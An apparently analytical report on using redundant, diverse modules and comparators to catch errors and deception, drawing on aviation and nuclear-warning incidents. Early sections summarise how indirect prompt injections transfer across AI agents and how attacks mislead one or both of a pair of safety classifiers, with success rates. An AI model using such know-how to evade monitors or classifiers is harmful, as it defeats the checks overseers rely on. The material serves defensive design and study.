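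*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often attacks that worked on one AI model also worked on others, across 13 leading models of 2025. The attacks came from a competition in which participants tried to manipulate AI agents through instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful inputs on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the inputs that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, worked on Opus.

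The value of a second model therefore depends on which model the adversary has misled. If Opus ran alongside Qwen, an input developed against Qwen would usually fail to fool Opus, so the models would disagree. An input that fooled Opus would often fool Qwen too, so the most capable adversaries would be the least likely to trigger a flag. The rates may be somewhat too high, because participants could take an approach that worked on one model and adapt it to others.

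Modules that share components may also share weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports on an earlier competition, found similar weaknesses in models from the same family or developer. Gupta and colleagues found that text used to mislead one model that processes both text and images tended to work better on another if both were built on the same language model. For altered images, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that the weakness lies mainly in the vision encoder, the part that turns an image into numbers for the language model. Two image-reading modules with different language models but the same encoder could therefore make the same mistake on an altered image, so comparing them may not reveal the deception.

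Voting gives only modest protection when misleading inputs affect most of the models. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) tested three image classifiers in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*. The stronger of two kinds of attack cut the accuracy of a majority vote from 97.89% to 61.74%. The paper compares this with the weakest model's 46.90%, but the best single model scored 56.77%, only about 5 percentage points below the vote.

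The vote also produced 338 errors of the most dangerous kind, such as reading a 30 speed limit as 80, compared with 118 for one of the models alone. This may be partly because the system used the weakest model's answer when all three models disagreed. A comparator would have flagged all of those disagreements.

### When the adversary knows about the second module

In ordinary use, a rare case that misleads both modules does little harm on average, but an adversary can look for that case and use it repeatedly. Suppose A and B have complementary weaknesses, but one flight pattern is both slow and new, and has a difficulty of 0.9 for each module. If this pattern makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary tracks, it adds 0.008 percentage points to the rate at which both modules are wrong. An adversary who flies only this pattern makes both modules wrong on 81% of hostile tracks, and few of the hostile tracks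 raise a flag, as with any case this hard.

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, shows how much the adversary's knowledge can matter. Safety classifiers score how likely a text is to be harmful. Leong took 49 harmful inputs that an automated attack had altered until one classifier scored them as safe, and checked whether a second classifier, which the attack had not targeted, scored them differently. One choice of second classifier exposed 37 of the 49, and the best exposed 46.

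The results were worse when the attack targeted both classifiers, with both giving a low score on 11 of 20 prompts. The two classifiers were versions of the same model, so a more varied pair might have done better. In another experiment, having to mislead both classifiers stopped the attack on 70% of prompts with one pair but only 30% with another. Leong found no strong evidence that differences in architecture made the second classifier useful, although four models were too few to rule this out. Some of the protection in the first test may have come simply from the attack not targeting the second classifier.

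Keeping the second module secret may help for a while, but an adversary who can watch how the system responds may learn to mislead it. An N-variant system doesn't need secrecy against the attacks it covers. For other systems, designers should estimate t using testers who know about both modules and try to mislead both at once.

### Provoking disagreement on purpose

An adversary who can't mislead both modules may still benefit from making them disagree. Suppose an operator needs two minutes to review a flag, and an adversary launches 40 cheap decoys that look like fighters on radar but not in infrared. The comparator correctly flags all 40, which take 80 minutes to review. If a real attacker arrives among them, the operator may be late to review it.

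How much harm this causes depends on what the system does while it waits. Cox and colleagues consider their system successful if an attack that could have stolen or altered data can, at worst, only shut down the service. That is a reasonable trade for many web servers, but air defence has no safe shutdown. If a system shuts down automatically on any disagreement, an adversary can also switch it off by causing one.

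Designers can reduce the effect by grouping flags that appear to share a cause and reviewing the tracks closest to a protected site first. Raising the comparator's threshold would also shorten the queue, but it would let more real deceptions through, which may be what the adversary wants.

### Byzantine fault tolerance

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose protecting AI systems with a method from distributed computing. A Byzantine fault is one in which a component may behave in any way at all, including sending different answers to different recipients. Byzantine fault tolerance lets the remaining components agree on one output anyway. To tolerate f faulty modules, it needs at least 3f + 1 modules in total, and 2f + 1 of them must support an output before the system accepts it.

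Tolerating one faulty module therefore takes four modules, three of which must agree. The system can't wait for all four, because the faulty one may never reply. Any two groups of three share at least two modules, and at least one of those is sound because only one module is faulty. A sound module won't support two different outputs, so the system can't accept both. With a reliable comparator, two modules are enough to detect a single wrong one, and three are enough to outvote it. The fourth removes the need to trust a central comparator.

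This protection is valuable if an adversary might take control of a module or the comparator. It does much less against decoys and spoofed signals. The method guarantees that sound modules will agree, but if they receive false data, they can follow the procedure perfectly and still agree on something false.

The guarantee also assumes that no more than f modules are faulty. If four modules each fail on 1% of cases and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about 0.06% of cases. But if two of the four share a weakness, an adversary who exploits it makes both fail at once, which exceeds the limit of one. Using seven modules raises the limit to two, but if all seven use the same radar track, one good decoy could mislead them all. deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge that a shared design flaw can void the guarantee, and recommend modules with different designs, training data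 and suppliers. The transfer experiments suggest that this will help, but they don't justify assuming that no more than f modules will be misled at once.

In deVadoss and Artzt's example of a self-driving car, four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag and one classifies it as a person, so the car continues. They assume that the lone module is mistaken, but the votes would be the same if someone had disguised a real obstacle and misled the other four. They suggest that future systems could pass a decision to a human when the modules cannot reach consensus, but four out of five is enough for consensus here, so no human would be asked to check.

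## What has happened in real systems that compare their modules?

In June 1980, a fault in a computer twice put false reports of a Soviet missile attack on displays at American military headquarters. The displays disagreed with one another and with the sensors, and officers soon concluded that no missiles were coming. By then, bomber crews had started their engines. Official records of this incident and of several in-flight accidents give some idea of what happens when parts of a working system disagree, or agree on something false.

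### The false missile counts of June 1980

NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, collected data from radars and satellites. Its computers sent missile counts to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers, to the National Military Command Center (NMCC) in the Pentagon, and to an alternate centre. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, explains that NORAD tested the lines by sending warning messages that normally showed zero missiles. A faulty part began to write other digits into these messages.

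The timeline for 3 June comes from the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Harold Brown to President Carter.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 missiles, then quickly 200; other centres show none |
| Under 2 | SAC orders crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The NMCC's display begins to show 200 |
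| Soon afterwards | The NMCC calls a conference of command posts; its display then shows 220 missiles, all of which have supposedly landed already |
| Later | Officers upgrade the conference, Pacific Command launches its airborne command post, and NORAD reports that there is no attack |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

The fault returned on 6 June. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the NMCC's showed 6 and the alternate centre's showed 2,020. Engineers had added a program after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but it did not do so in time. SAC again sent crews to their aircraft. NORAD said at once that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The command posts had set up an open telephone line between them after the first incident, and this may have helped.

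Officers had two reasons to doubt the displays, and the better one was that the warning sensors had reported no launch. According to a White House fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the Secretary of Defense (Brzezinski, 1980), important warning sensors were connected directly to SAC and the NMCC as well as to NORAD. The sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's counts, and according to the Secretary of Defense, duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The Secretary was reassuring the president, but the fact sheet also reports that strong signs of an error were available.

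The counts differed because the faulty part inserted digits at random, not because the command posts used different methods, so the disagreement was partly luck. If the part had changed every message in the same way, all the displays would have shown the same attack.

Something similar had happened seven months earlier, on 9 November 1979, when data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live system and the same information appeared at NORAD, SAC and the NMCC. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. An aide telephoned Brzezinski at night to report 250 missiles, and then 2,200. According to the memoirs of Robert Gates, who had worked with Brzezinski, a further call came one minute before Brzezinski meant to wake Carter, saying that other warning systems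 were not reporting any launches. Comparing the displays with separate sensors revealed the error, which comparing the displays only with one another would have missed.

### Why the bombers were alerted, and the rule that followed

SAC's controller noticed the disagreement but alerted the crews anyway. Standard procedure was to do so even when the data were ambiguous, because bombers still on the ground when missiles landed would be lost. Starting engines was also easy to reverse, and on 3 June SAC's commander soon told the crews to shut the engines down and stay aboard.

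But each alert carried risks. The Secretary of Defense worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces preparing and alert their own. A defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

On 12 and 27 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff issued new procedures. Commanders were not to move their forces or raise their readiness because of computer-generated warnings unless data directly from the sensors confirmed the threat. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, gives a slightly different rule for SAC, which could act on direct sensor data or if NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning. Under either version, a disagreement between the computer and the sensors would now hold the bombers back, where before it had only made officers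 doubtful. The new procedures could also delay the response to a real attack.

NORAD's command post received information by a separate route, so the false counts had never appeared there, and its staff could not see what the computers were sending to everyone else. GAO reports that NORAD also added a display of outgoing messages and a program to check that each message matched its source data.

### Petrov and the silent radar

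On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge of a command bunker near Moscow, judged the alarm false. Ground radar showed nothing unusual, but accounts differ on how much that influenced him. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) reports that, by his own later account, his main reason was that he expected a real American attack to begin with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites.

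The radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did, so it would have shown nothing when the alarm sounded, whether or not the attack was real. The lack of radar detections became good evidence of a false alarm only once missiles should have come into view. The incident is therefore a weaker example of two sensors disagreeing than it may appear. Petrov mostly compared the satellite report with his own idea of how a war would start, which would have misled him if an attacker had begun with a few missiles.

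### Ariane 501: identical units

The European rocket Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the rocket's main computer would switch to the other if the active one failed.

About 37 seconds into Ariane 5's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both inertial reference units shut down. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) found that the backup had stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle before the active unit, for the same reason. During a calculation that served no purpose after lift-off, each had tried to convert a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, which gains horizontal speed more slowly early in its flight, and on Ariane 5 the number was too big.

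The active unit then sent a diagnostic message, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket veered off course and broke up.

Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's flight path, so the situation was unfamiliar in the strict sense. Comparing their outputs would have given no useful warning, because both units shut down almost simultaneously. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board traced the design to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. Identical copies protect well against such faults, but here the software shut down two units whose hardware was working.

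A unit with separately written software might have kept working, since the fault lay in one unprotected conversion. But the specification left out Ariane 5's flight path, so a second team could also have assumed the lower speeds of Ariane 4. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* gives another remedy, which is that no sensor should be allowed to stop sending its best available data. Comparing modules also requires this, because a comparator can't compare readings it doesn't receive.

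### Two frozen sensors against one

An Airbus A320 has three sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift. The flight computers normally intervene before this happens.

On 27 November 2008, an A320 operated by XL Airways Germany took off from Perpignan in France for checks before it was returned to its owner, Air New Zealand. Workers had rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, probably without covering the sensors properly. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water inside two of the sensors froze soon after the aircraft reached about 32,000 feet, and they stuck at 4.2 and 3.7 degrees. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that they did not move again.

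The crew did not know this when they slowed the aircraft at about 4,000 feet to check that the stall protection worked. The protection never activated because the two frozen sensors still agreed to within half a degree and in effect outvoted the working sensor. The working sensor did set off the stall warning, at 99 knots. The recordings stopped 62 seconds later, when the aircraft hit the sea, and all seven people on board died.

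The same three sensors therefore gave opposite results, because the protection relied on the pair that matched, while a single sensor was enough to trigger the warning. But the warning came late, and another disagreement then made the aircraft harder to fly. As it rolled and pitched, its airspeed readings diverged, and the flight computers treated this as a failure of all three air-data computers. They switched off the automatic adjustment of the tail while it was set fully nose-up. The crew received a message to adjust it by hand, but the captain did not do so.

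The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The Airbus manual required the crew to do this check above 10,000 feet and to review the expected speeds beforehand. The crew had no specific training for such flights and were improvising after a controller refused their original plan.

Much the same fault occurred in a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on 5 November 2014. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* reports that two sensors froze during the climb and gave an angle of 4.5 degrees. This exceeded the 4.2-degree limit for that speed, so the protection pushed the nose down unnecessarily, and the aircraft lost 4,000 feet. The remaining sensor was correct. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* reports that the system ignored it because it differed from the other two by more than the permitted amount.

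The comparator detected the disagreement, but the vote then discarded the correct reading. The aircraft's maintenance system also reported a fault in the correct sensor. Technicians on the ground looked at all three readings and told the crew that the other two sensors might be frozen. This is a reason to show people the separate values as well as the result of the vote. A designer could also check each sensor against its own recent history, since an angle that never changes while an aircraft climbs and slows down is suspicious even if another sensor matches it.

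### Disagreements that crews could not use, or never saw

On 1 June 2009, the systems on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, detected a disagreement between airspeed measurements. Ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air. AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the investigators' finding of a "temporary inconsistency between the measured airspeeds". The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a mode with fewer protections.

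The captain had just left the cockpit, and the two copilots destabilised the aircraft with their control inputs. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The aircraft fell from 35,000 feet into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes (AeroSafety World, 2012), and all 228 people on board died. Sage and Hepher, reporting for Reuters, list pilot error, inadequate training, defective sensors and weak oversight among the causes.

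The autopilot on Flight 447 reasonably stopped relying on speeds that didn't match, but this left the crew to diagnose a fault and fly the aircraft by hand at the same time. In the radar example, the operator keeps the same controls after a flag. Designers who plan to hand control to a person whenever modules disagree are assuming that the person can take over within seconds, in the same conditions that made the modules disagree.

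The Boeing 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, and Boeing intended every MAX to alert the crew when the sensors differed too much. But the software displayed the alert only if the airline had also bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so on many aircraft the crew would not have seen it. In October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea after an automatic system that relied on one badly miscalibrated sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

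Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the factors that contributed to the crash. The fault had appeared on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew saw no alert to report, so the maintenance staff had less information about the fault. The alert might not have saved the final flight, because it would not have stopped the automatic system. It could have been more useful the day before, when there was time to inspect the sensor.

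### Two physically different kinds of sensor

The rule of June 1980 protects against false data created inside a computer, but sensors can also detect something real that isn't an attack. GAO lists five occasions between October 1979 and June 1980 when officers held a threat assessment conference, the type of meeting they called on 3 June. Three began with false data in NORAD's computers. One of the other two began when a radar picked up a rocket body falling out of orbit, and the other when one of four Soviet missiles fired in a training exercise seemed to be heading for the United States. Direct sensor data would have confirmed a real object in those two cases.

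A stricter safeguard, dual phenomenology, requires two physically different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack. The United States mainly uses infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and radar, which detects radio waves reflected from the missile. Sunlight reflected from a cloud can register as heat on an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo like a missile's. Old rocket parts reflect radar but have no hot exhaust.

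Descriptions of the American rule differ on what it controls. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes it as a condition for launching a retaliatory strike. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before the system issues any alert. If the rule applies only to the decision to strike, a false warning from a single source could still trigger engine starts and the launch of command aircraft.

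The requirement can also hold back a true warning. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not detect them even when radar does. For these weapons, a missing infrared signal is poor evidence that the radar is wrong.

### When sensor data are fused

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one assessment. It can reduce the effect of noise, keep working after a sensor fails, and detect a target sooner. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe a NORAD system called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data previously stayed in separate systems, so NORAD could not see all of it together. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to speed up fusion in missile warning and to reduce false alarms.

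A fused result can hide whether the sensors agreed. Suppose a satellite reading is 10,000 times as likely during an attack as in peacetime, while the radar's failure to detect anything is 10 times as likely in peacetime as during an attack. A program that treats the two as independent evidence divides 10,000 by 10 and reports that the data favour an attack by 1,000 to 1. A commander who sees only that result would not know that the radar had found nothing. And if an unfamiliar kind of glare is causing the satellite reading, the figure of 10,000 is wrong, because it came from familiar conditions. Under dual phenomenology, the attack would remain unconfirmed without a radar detection, however strong the satellite reading was.

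This problem can arise without AI, since the calculation above is a single division. A trained model can make it worse if nobody can trace its result back to particular sensors. Richter and Tom argue that under severe time pressure, operators may come to rely on a high-confidence fused result instead of checking that two separate systems agree.

Richter and Tom apply the argument to China, which has built both the radars and the infrared satellites that dual phenomenology needs. Chinese military researchers have published designs that fuse sensor data to recognise ballistic missiles faster, and several analysts hope that AI will separate real alarms from false ones. Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks the safeguard of dual phenomenology. Their evidence is indirect, because research papers don't reveal the rules that officers follow. They also acknowledge that fusion is compatible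 with dual phenomenology, and that secrecy makes it hard to be confident in any assessment.

American policy puts more emphasis on human control. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command promising to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear weapons. But a human who sees only a combined assessment lacks the evidence that duty officers used in June 1980, when the display showed the false counts beside sensors that had detected nothing. A warning system could avoid this by also showing a separate assessment from each kind of sensor. Richter and Tom would treat such separate assessments as a sign that China had kept the safeguard.

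### Disagreements that leave no record

We can't tell from these cases how often disagreement gives a useful warning. We would need to know how many flags appeared, how many pointed to a real problem, and how many errors raised no flag. Investigators write reports about crashes and about alarms that led to bombers being moved, but there is rarely a report when an operator notices a discrepancy, checks another instrument and carries on.

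The records from 1980 show that official lists can omit warning errors. On 28 May, six days before the first bomber alert, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds while the alternate centre's showed 9,000. Staff recognised the error immediately and took no action. Because nobody called a conference, the event is not on GAO's list, and the public did not learn of it until the National Security Archive published the documents in 2012. The Archive also cites the nuclear-weapons analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that warning failures continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

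Shared errors that do no harm are even harder to count. If two sensors on an A320 freeze at the same time and thaw before anything depends on them, the crew may never find out. The frozen sensors on the XL Airways aircraft were discovered because it crashed, and those on the Lufthansa aircraft because its nose dropped.

It is also hard to know what would have happened without the disagreement. In 1980, officers may have doubted the displays partly because no crisis made an attack seem likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same false alarms could have ended worse during a confrontation with Moscow or a Soviet missile test. During a test, the sensors might have shown a real launch just as the displays showed the false counts.

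## How many harmless disagreements must be screened out?

Two modules can disagree even when both are working correctly. Because dangerous moments are usually rare, these harmless disagreements can make up nearly all of the flags an operator receives. Designers can screen them out in several ways, but each way also hides some real errors.

### Why correct programs disagree

Suppose two teams write module A to the same specification, which calls for an urgent scoring method if an aircraft could reach the protected site within 60 seconds and a routine method otherwise. For one aircraft, the first program calculates 59.9999 seconds and the second 60.0001. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so two programs that do the same calculation in a different order can round it differently. The first program uses the urgent method and gives a score of 0.8, while the second uses the routine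 method and gives 0.4. The gap raises a flag, although neither program has a fault and either score is reasonable for an aircraft about a minute away.

Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1989) identified and named this difficulty in *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software*. Adding a third program doesn't solve it. As the textbook chapter *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* explains, one cut-off can separate the first program from the other two, and a later cut-off can separate those two from each other. The three programs then give three different results, possibly all acceptable, and the voter finds no majority. A system of fault-free programs can therefore fail on a case that any one of them would have handled.

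A tolerance band around the cut-off, however wide, only moves the point at which the programs disagree. They could treat any time within half a second of the cut-off as equal to it, so that 59.9999 and 60.0001 both lead to the urgent method. But they would then disagree around 60.5 seconds, where one may calculate 60.4999 and the other 60.5001.

Rounding fails for the same reason. Brilliant and colleagues proved that if the programs can't exchange values, the only rule that always gives nearby numbers the same result is one that gives every number the same result. Suppose a rule gives the same result for any two neighbouring whole numbers. Then 1 and 2 must give the same result, as must 2 and 3, and so on, so all whole numbers give the same result. A program using this rule couldn't distinguish an aircraft one minute away from one an hour away.

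How often this happens depends on the application. Suppose arrival times are spread evenly between 0 and 600 seconds and the two programs differ by 0.0002 seconds. The chance that a given cut-off falls between their answers is 0.0002/600, or 1 in 3 million. With 200 aircraft on the radar, each updated once a second, the programs would split about once every four hours. With 50 such cut-offs, they would split about once every five minutes.

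Language models can also give different answers to the same question when run on different hardware. They write an answer one token at a time, often by choosing whichever token has the highest probability. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same model the same question on different hardware set-ups. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once one token differs, the rest of the answer can differ too. For one reasoning model, accuracy on a mathematics test varied across 12 set-ups with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Calculating with more digits removed nearly all of the variation.

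*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a model's choices when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Only 62 of 32,640 choices changed, all where the top two options were nearly tied. But an answer contains many choices, and in a test on school mathematics 53.8% of answers differed by at least one token. Two identical copies of a language model can therefore disagree when neither is faulty.

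### Timing, noise and wording

Modules may also read their inputs at different times. If an aircraft is turning at 3 degrees a second and one module's reading is one second older than the other's, the two modules use headings 3 degrees apart. Modules with separate sensors also receive different inputs, because each sensor's measurements contain some random error.

Some designers introduce such differences deliberately. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, describes a proposal to give two programs readings from successive moments, so that one might avoid a fault that the other triggers. The system must then correct for the time difference before comparing the outputs.

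An unclear specification can cause the same disagreement repeatedly, for example over every unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. Reviewing the first few flags is worthwhile because clarifying the requirement and changing one module can remove all the later ones. Designers can also settle some details in advance, as Ron and colleagues did by giving all their coding agents the same function for comparing real numbers. Programs that use such a function apply the same tolerance, but they can still disagree about values near the limit, and a fault in the function would affect all of them.

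Harmless disagreements also arise when one module tends to score higher than another. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three language models graded written answers, with the same pass/fail cut-off of 3.0 for each model. GPT wrongly passed 77 answers and wrongly failed 77, while Qianwen wrongly passed only 44 but wrongly failed 125. Some of the 155 disagreements may therefore reflect differences in strictness. Adjusting each model's cut-off could remove some of these, but the 89 answers that all three models misjudged would still need another check.

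When modules answer in words, a comparator that looks for identical text will raise many needless flags. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) gives the example of "The early Polish state" and "Poland", which share no words but can mean the same thing in context. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), a study of question answering, 888 of Claude Opus 4.6's answers didn't match the reference wording. An automated judge rated 315 of them as having the same meaning as the reference, and another 536 as different in meaning but supported by the passage the question was about. Only 37 failed both tests, though the number of real errors would be higher if the judge was too lenient.

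A language model can compare meanings instead of words, but it also makes mistakes. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, a small judge model's accuracy differed from a much larger one's by 1.4% on average. Where they differed, the small model usually rejected an unusual rewording that the larger one accepted. Such mistakes would cause false alarms in a warning system.

### What each remedy misses

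The comparator's tolerance, such as the gap of 0.3 in the radar example, screens out small differences between final scores, but it doesn't help when a cut-off inside the programs turns a tiny difference into a large one. Designers can avoid some of these jumps by making the score change gradually around 60 seconds, at least until someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. A tolerance also hides small real errors. In Bishop's reactor example, one of the two faults that comparison missed was a calculation error within the tolerance.

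A persistence rule raises a flag only if the disagreement lasts for several readings. This works well when the inputs keep changing and the programs don't carry earlier decisions forward, because the aircraft soon moves away from the cut-off. Bishop notes that in the missile-launch task used by Knight and Leveson, such a discrepancy would delay a launch by only a few cycles. But the rule also delays real warnings and misses brief ones. If a radar updates every four seconds, waiting for three readings in a row delays the warning by eight seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 300 metres a second covers 2.4 kilometres.

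Some harmless disagreements never end. *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues* describes a program that classifies a sensor as failed and ignores it from then on. Another correct program may classify the same sensor as barely acceptable and keep using it. The two can go on giving different outputs long after the borderline reading has passed, so a persistence rule would not screen out these disagreements.

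Brilliant and colleagues proposed having each program send a signal when a value it used was very close to a cut-off. The comparator then ignores that program's result. This prevents many harmless flags but removes protection while the signal lasts, and a faulty program might send the signal too. An adversary who knew the cut-offs could trigger the signal on purpose by flying close to one.

Another possible test is to shift the inputs slightly, within the sensor's margin of error, and see whether the disagreement disappears. Knight reports results that suggest this would be risky. The researchers took seven faults from the 1986 missile-launch programs and moved the radar points by 0.001 on a scale 80 units wide. For four of the faults, the program then almost always gave the right answer. Shifting inputs is therefore an easy way to avoid some faults, but a designer who assumed that a disagreement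 was harmless because it disappeared would dismiss those four.

Programs can also exchange an intermediate value and agree on one figure before comparing it with a cut-off. This prevents them from landing on opposite sides of the cut-off, but Bishop warns that it forces the designs to have points in common, which may make them less diverse. Modules A and B may have no intermediate values to exchange, since only A calculates an arrival time.

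Comparing only the modules' conclusions screens out many small differences, since two programs can calculate slightly different times and still both output "threat", but it can also hide faults. Bishop describes programs that output 1 if any of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, its output is still correct whenever another condition is true. The fault shows only when all the others are false, which is also when a fault in the other program shows. If the correct output is 0 in 1% of cases, two programs whose internal errors are independent will fail together about 100 times as often as expected from their separate failure rates. Bishop thinks the missile-launch task may be close to a worst case for this effect.

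Modules are also more likely to make the same error when there are fewer possible outputs. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) presents a model for such cases that treats agreement and correctness separately.

### Rare events

Suppose a comparator misses 9.6% of dangerous moments and wrongly flags 9.6% of ordinary ones. The figure comes from the Tesla experiment by Fridman and colleagues. In an evenly split sample like theirs, 90.4% of flags mark dangerous moments. The table shows the results if only one moment in 1,000 is dangerous.

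| | Number in 100,000 moments | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | about 90 | about 10 |
| Ordinary | 99,900 | about 9,590 | about 90,310 |

Only about 90 of the 9,680 flags are real, or 0.93%. In general, if p is the share of moments that are dangerous, s the share of those that the comparator flags, and f the share of ordinary moments that it flags:

share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1−p)f)

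f would have to fall to about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of its current value, for half the flags to be real. If each moment lasts one second, the current rate would produce about 345 false flags an hour, although many would belong to the same episode.

Requiring three flags in a row could greatly reduce false flags, depending on how independent successive readings are. If they were fully independent, the false-flag rate would fall to 0.096³, or about 0.09%, and 46% of the remaining flags would be real, but the share of dangerous moments missed would rise from 9.6% to 26%. Successive readings usually resemble each other, however, and if whatever causes a false flag always lasts for three readings, the rule removes no false flags.

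### A rule for the threshold

A flag can be worth reviewing even if it is probably false. Let q be the probability that the answer the operator would otherwise use is wrong, given the gap between the modules. Let c be the cost of a review, L the cost of a missed error, and r the chance that a review corrects the error. Without a review, the expected loss is qL. With one, it is c + q(1−r)L, because some errors survive. The review is worthwhile if the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to:

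q > c / (rL)

If a missed error costs 500 times as much as a review, and reviews correct half of errors, flags are worth reviewing when q exceeds 0.4%. The comparator whose flags are real 0.93% of the time would meet that threshold. If a missed error costs only 100 times as much, the threshold rises to 2%, and the same flags aren't worth reviewing.

The rule assumes reviews never turn a right answer into a wrong one. With q at 0.93% and r at one half, reviewers who wrongly overturn more than about 1 in 200 correct answers do more harm than good, even if reviews are free and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

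A designer should apply the rule to flags just above the threshold, not to the average flag. In the invented example below, c is 1, L is 100 and r is one half, so q must exceed 2%.

| Gap between scores | Flags a day | Share with a wrong answer (q) | Average gain per review (rqL − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 300 | 1% | −0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 80 | 5% | 1.5 |
| Above 0.7 | 20 | 30% | 14 |

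The 300 flags with the smallest gaps cost more to review than they save, even though the average rate of wrong answers across all 400 flags, 3.25%, seems high enough to justify reviewing them all. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the total daily gain from 250 to 400.

### When reviewers are short of time

If the operator has time for only 20 reviews a day, the threshold in this example has to rise to 0.7. Reviewing a flag with a gap of 0.6 would still have a net benefit, but it would take time from reviewing a flag with a much larger one.

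The size of the gap is a poor guide if some errors matter more than others. Suppose a track with a gap of 0.4 is heading for a crowded site, where the loss from a missed error is 1,000 instead of 100. Reviewing it saves an expected 5, compared with 2.5 for an ordinary track with a gap of 0.6. With limited time, the operator should first review the flags with the largest rqL per minute of work.

A threshold that fills all of the operator's time is too low, because flags don't arrive evenly. If every review takes two minutes, an operator can handle 30 an hour. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about one minute when flags arrive at random at 15 an hour, and nine minutes at 27 an hour, which is longer than an operator would have to respond to many attacks.

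### Thresholds set on familiar cases

Designers usually estimate q from past cases, but an unfamiliar aircraft can change how often a given gap accompanies a wrong answer. A gap of 0.2 might accompany a wrong answer on one track in 1,000 in ordinary traffic, but on one track in five for a new drone that both modules handle badly. A threshold of 0.3 would miss all of these errors. The car-body networks that Tangsali and colleagues tested had a similar weakness, because their errors grew much more than their disagreement did on estate cars.

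New conditions can also increase harmless disagreement. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching caused no numerical differences in one model when inputs were 512 tokens long. At 384 tokens, it caused differences in more than half of the model's steps for some batch sizes. Engineers who tested only at 512 tokens might set the threshold near zero and then get many false alarms at 384.

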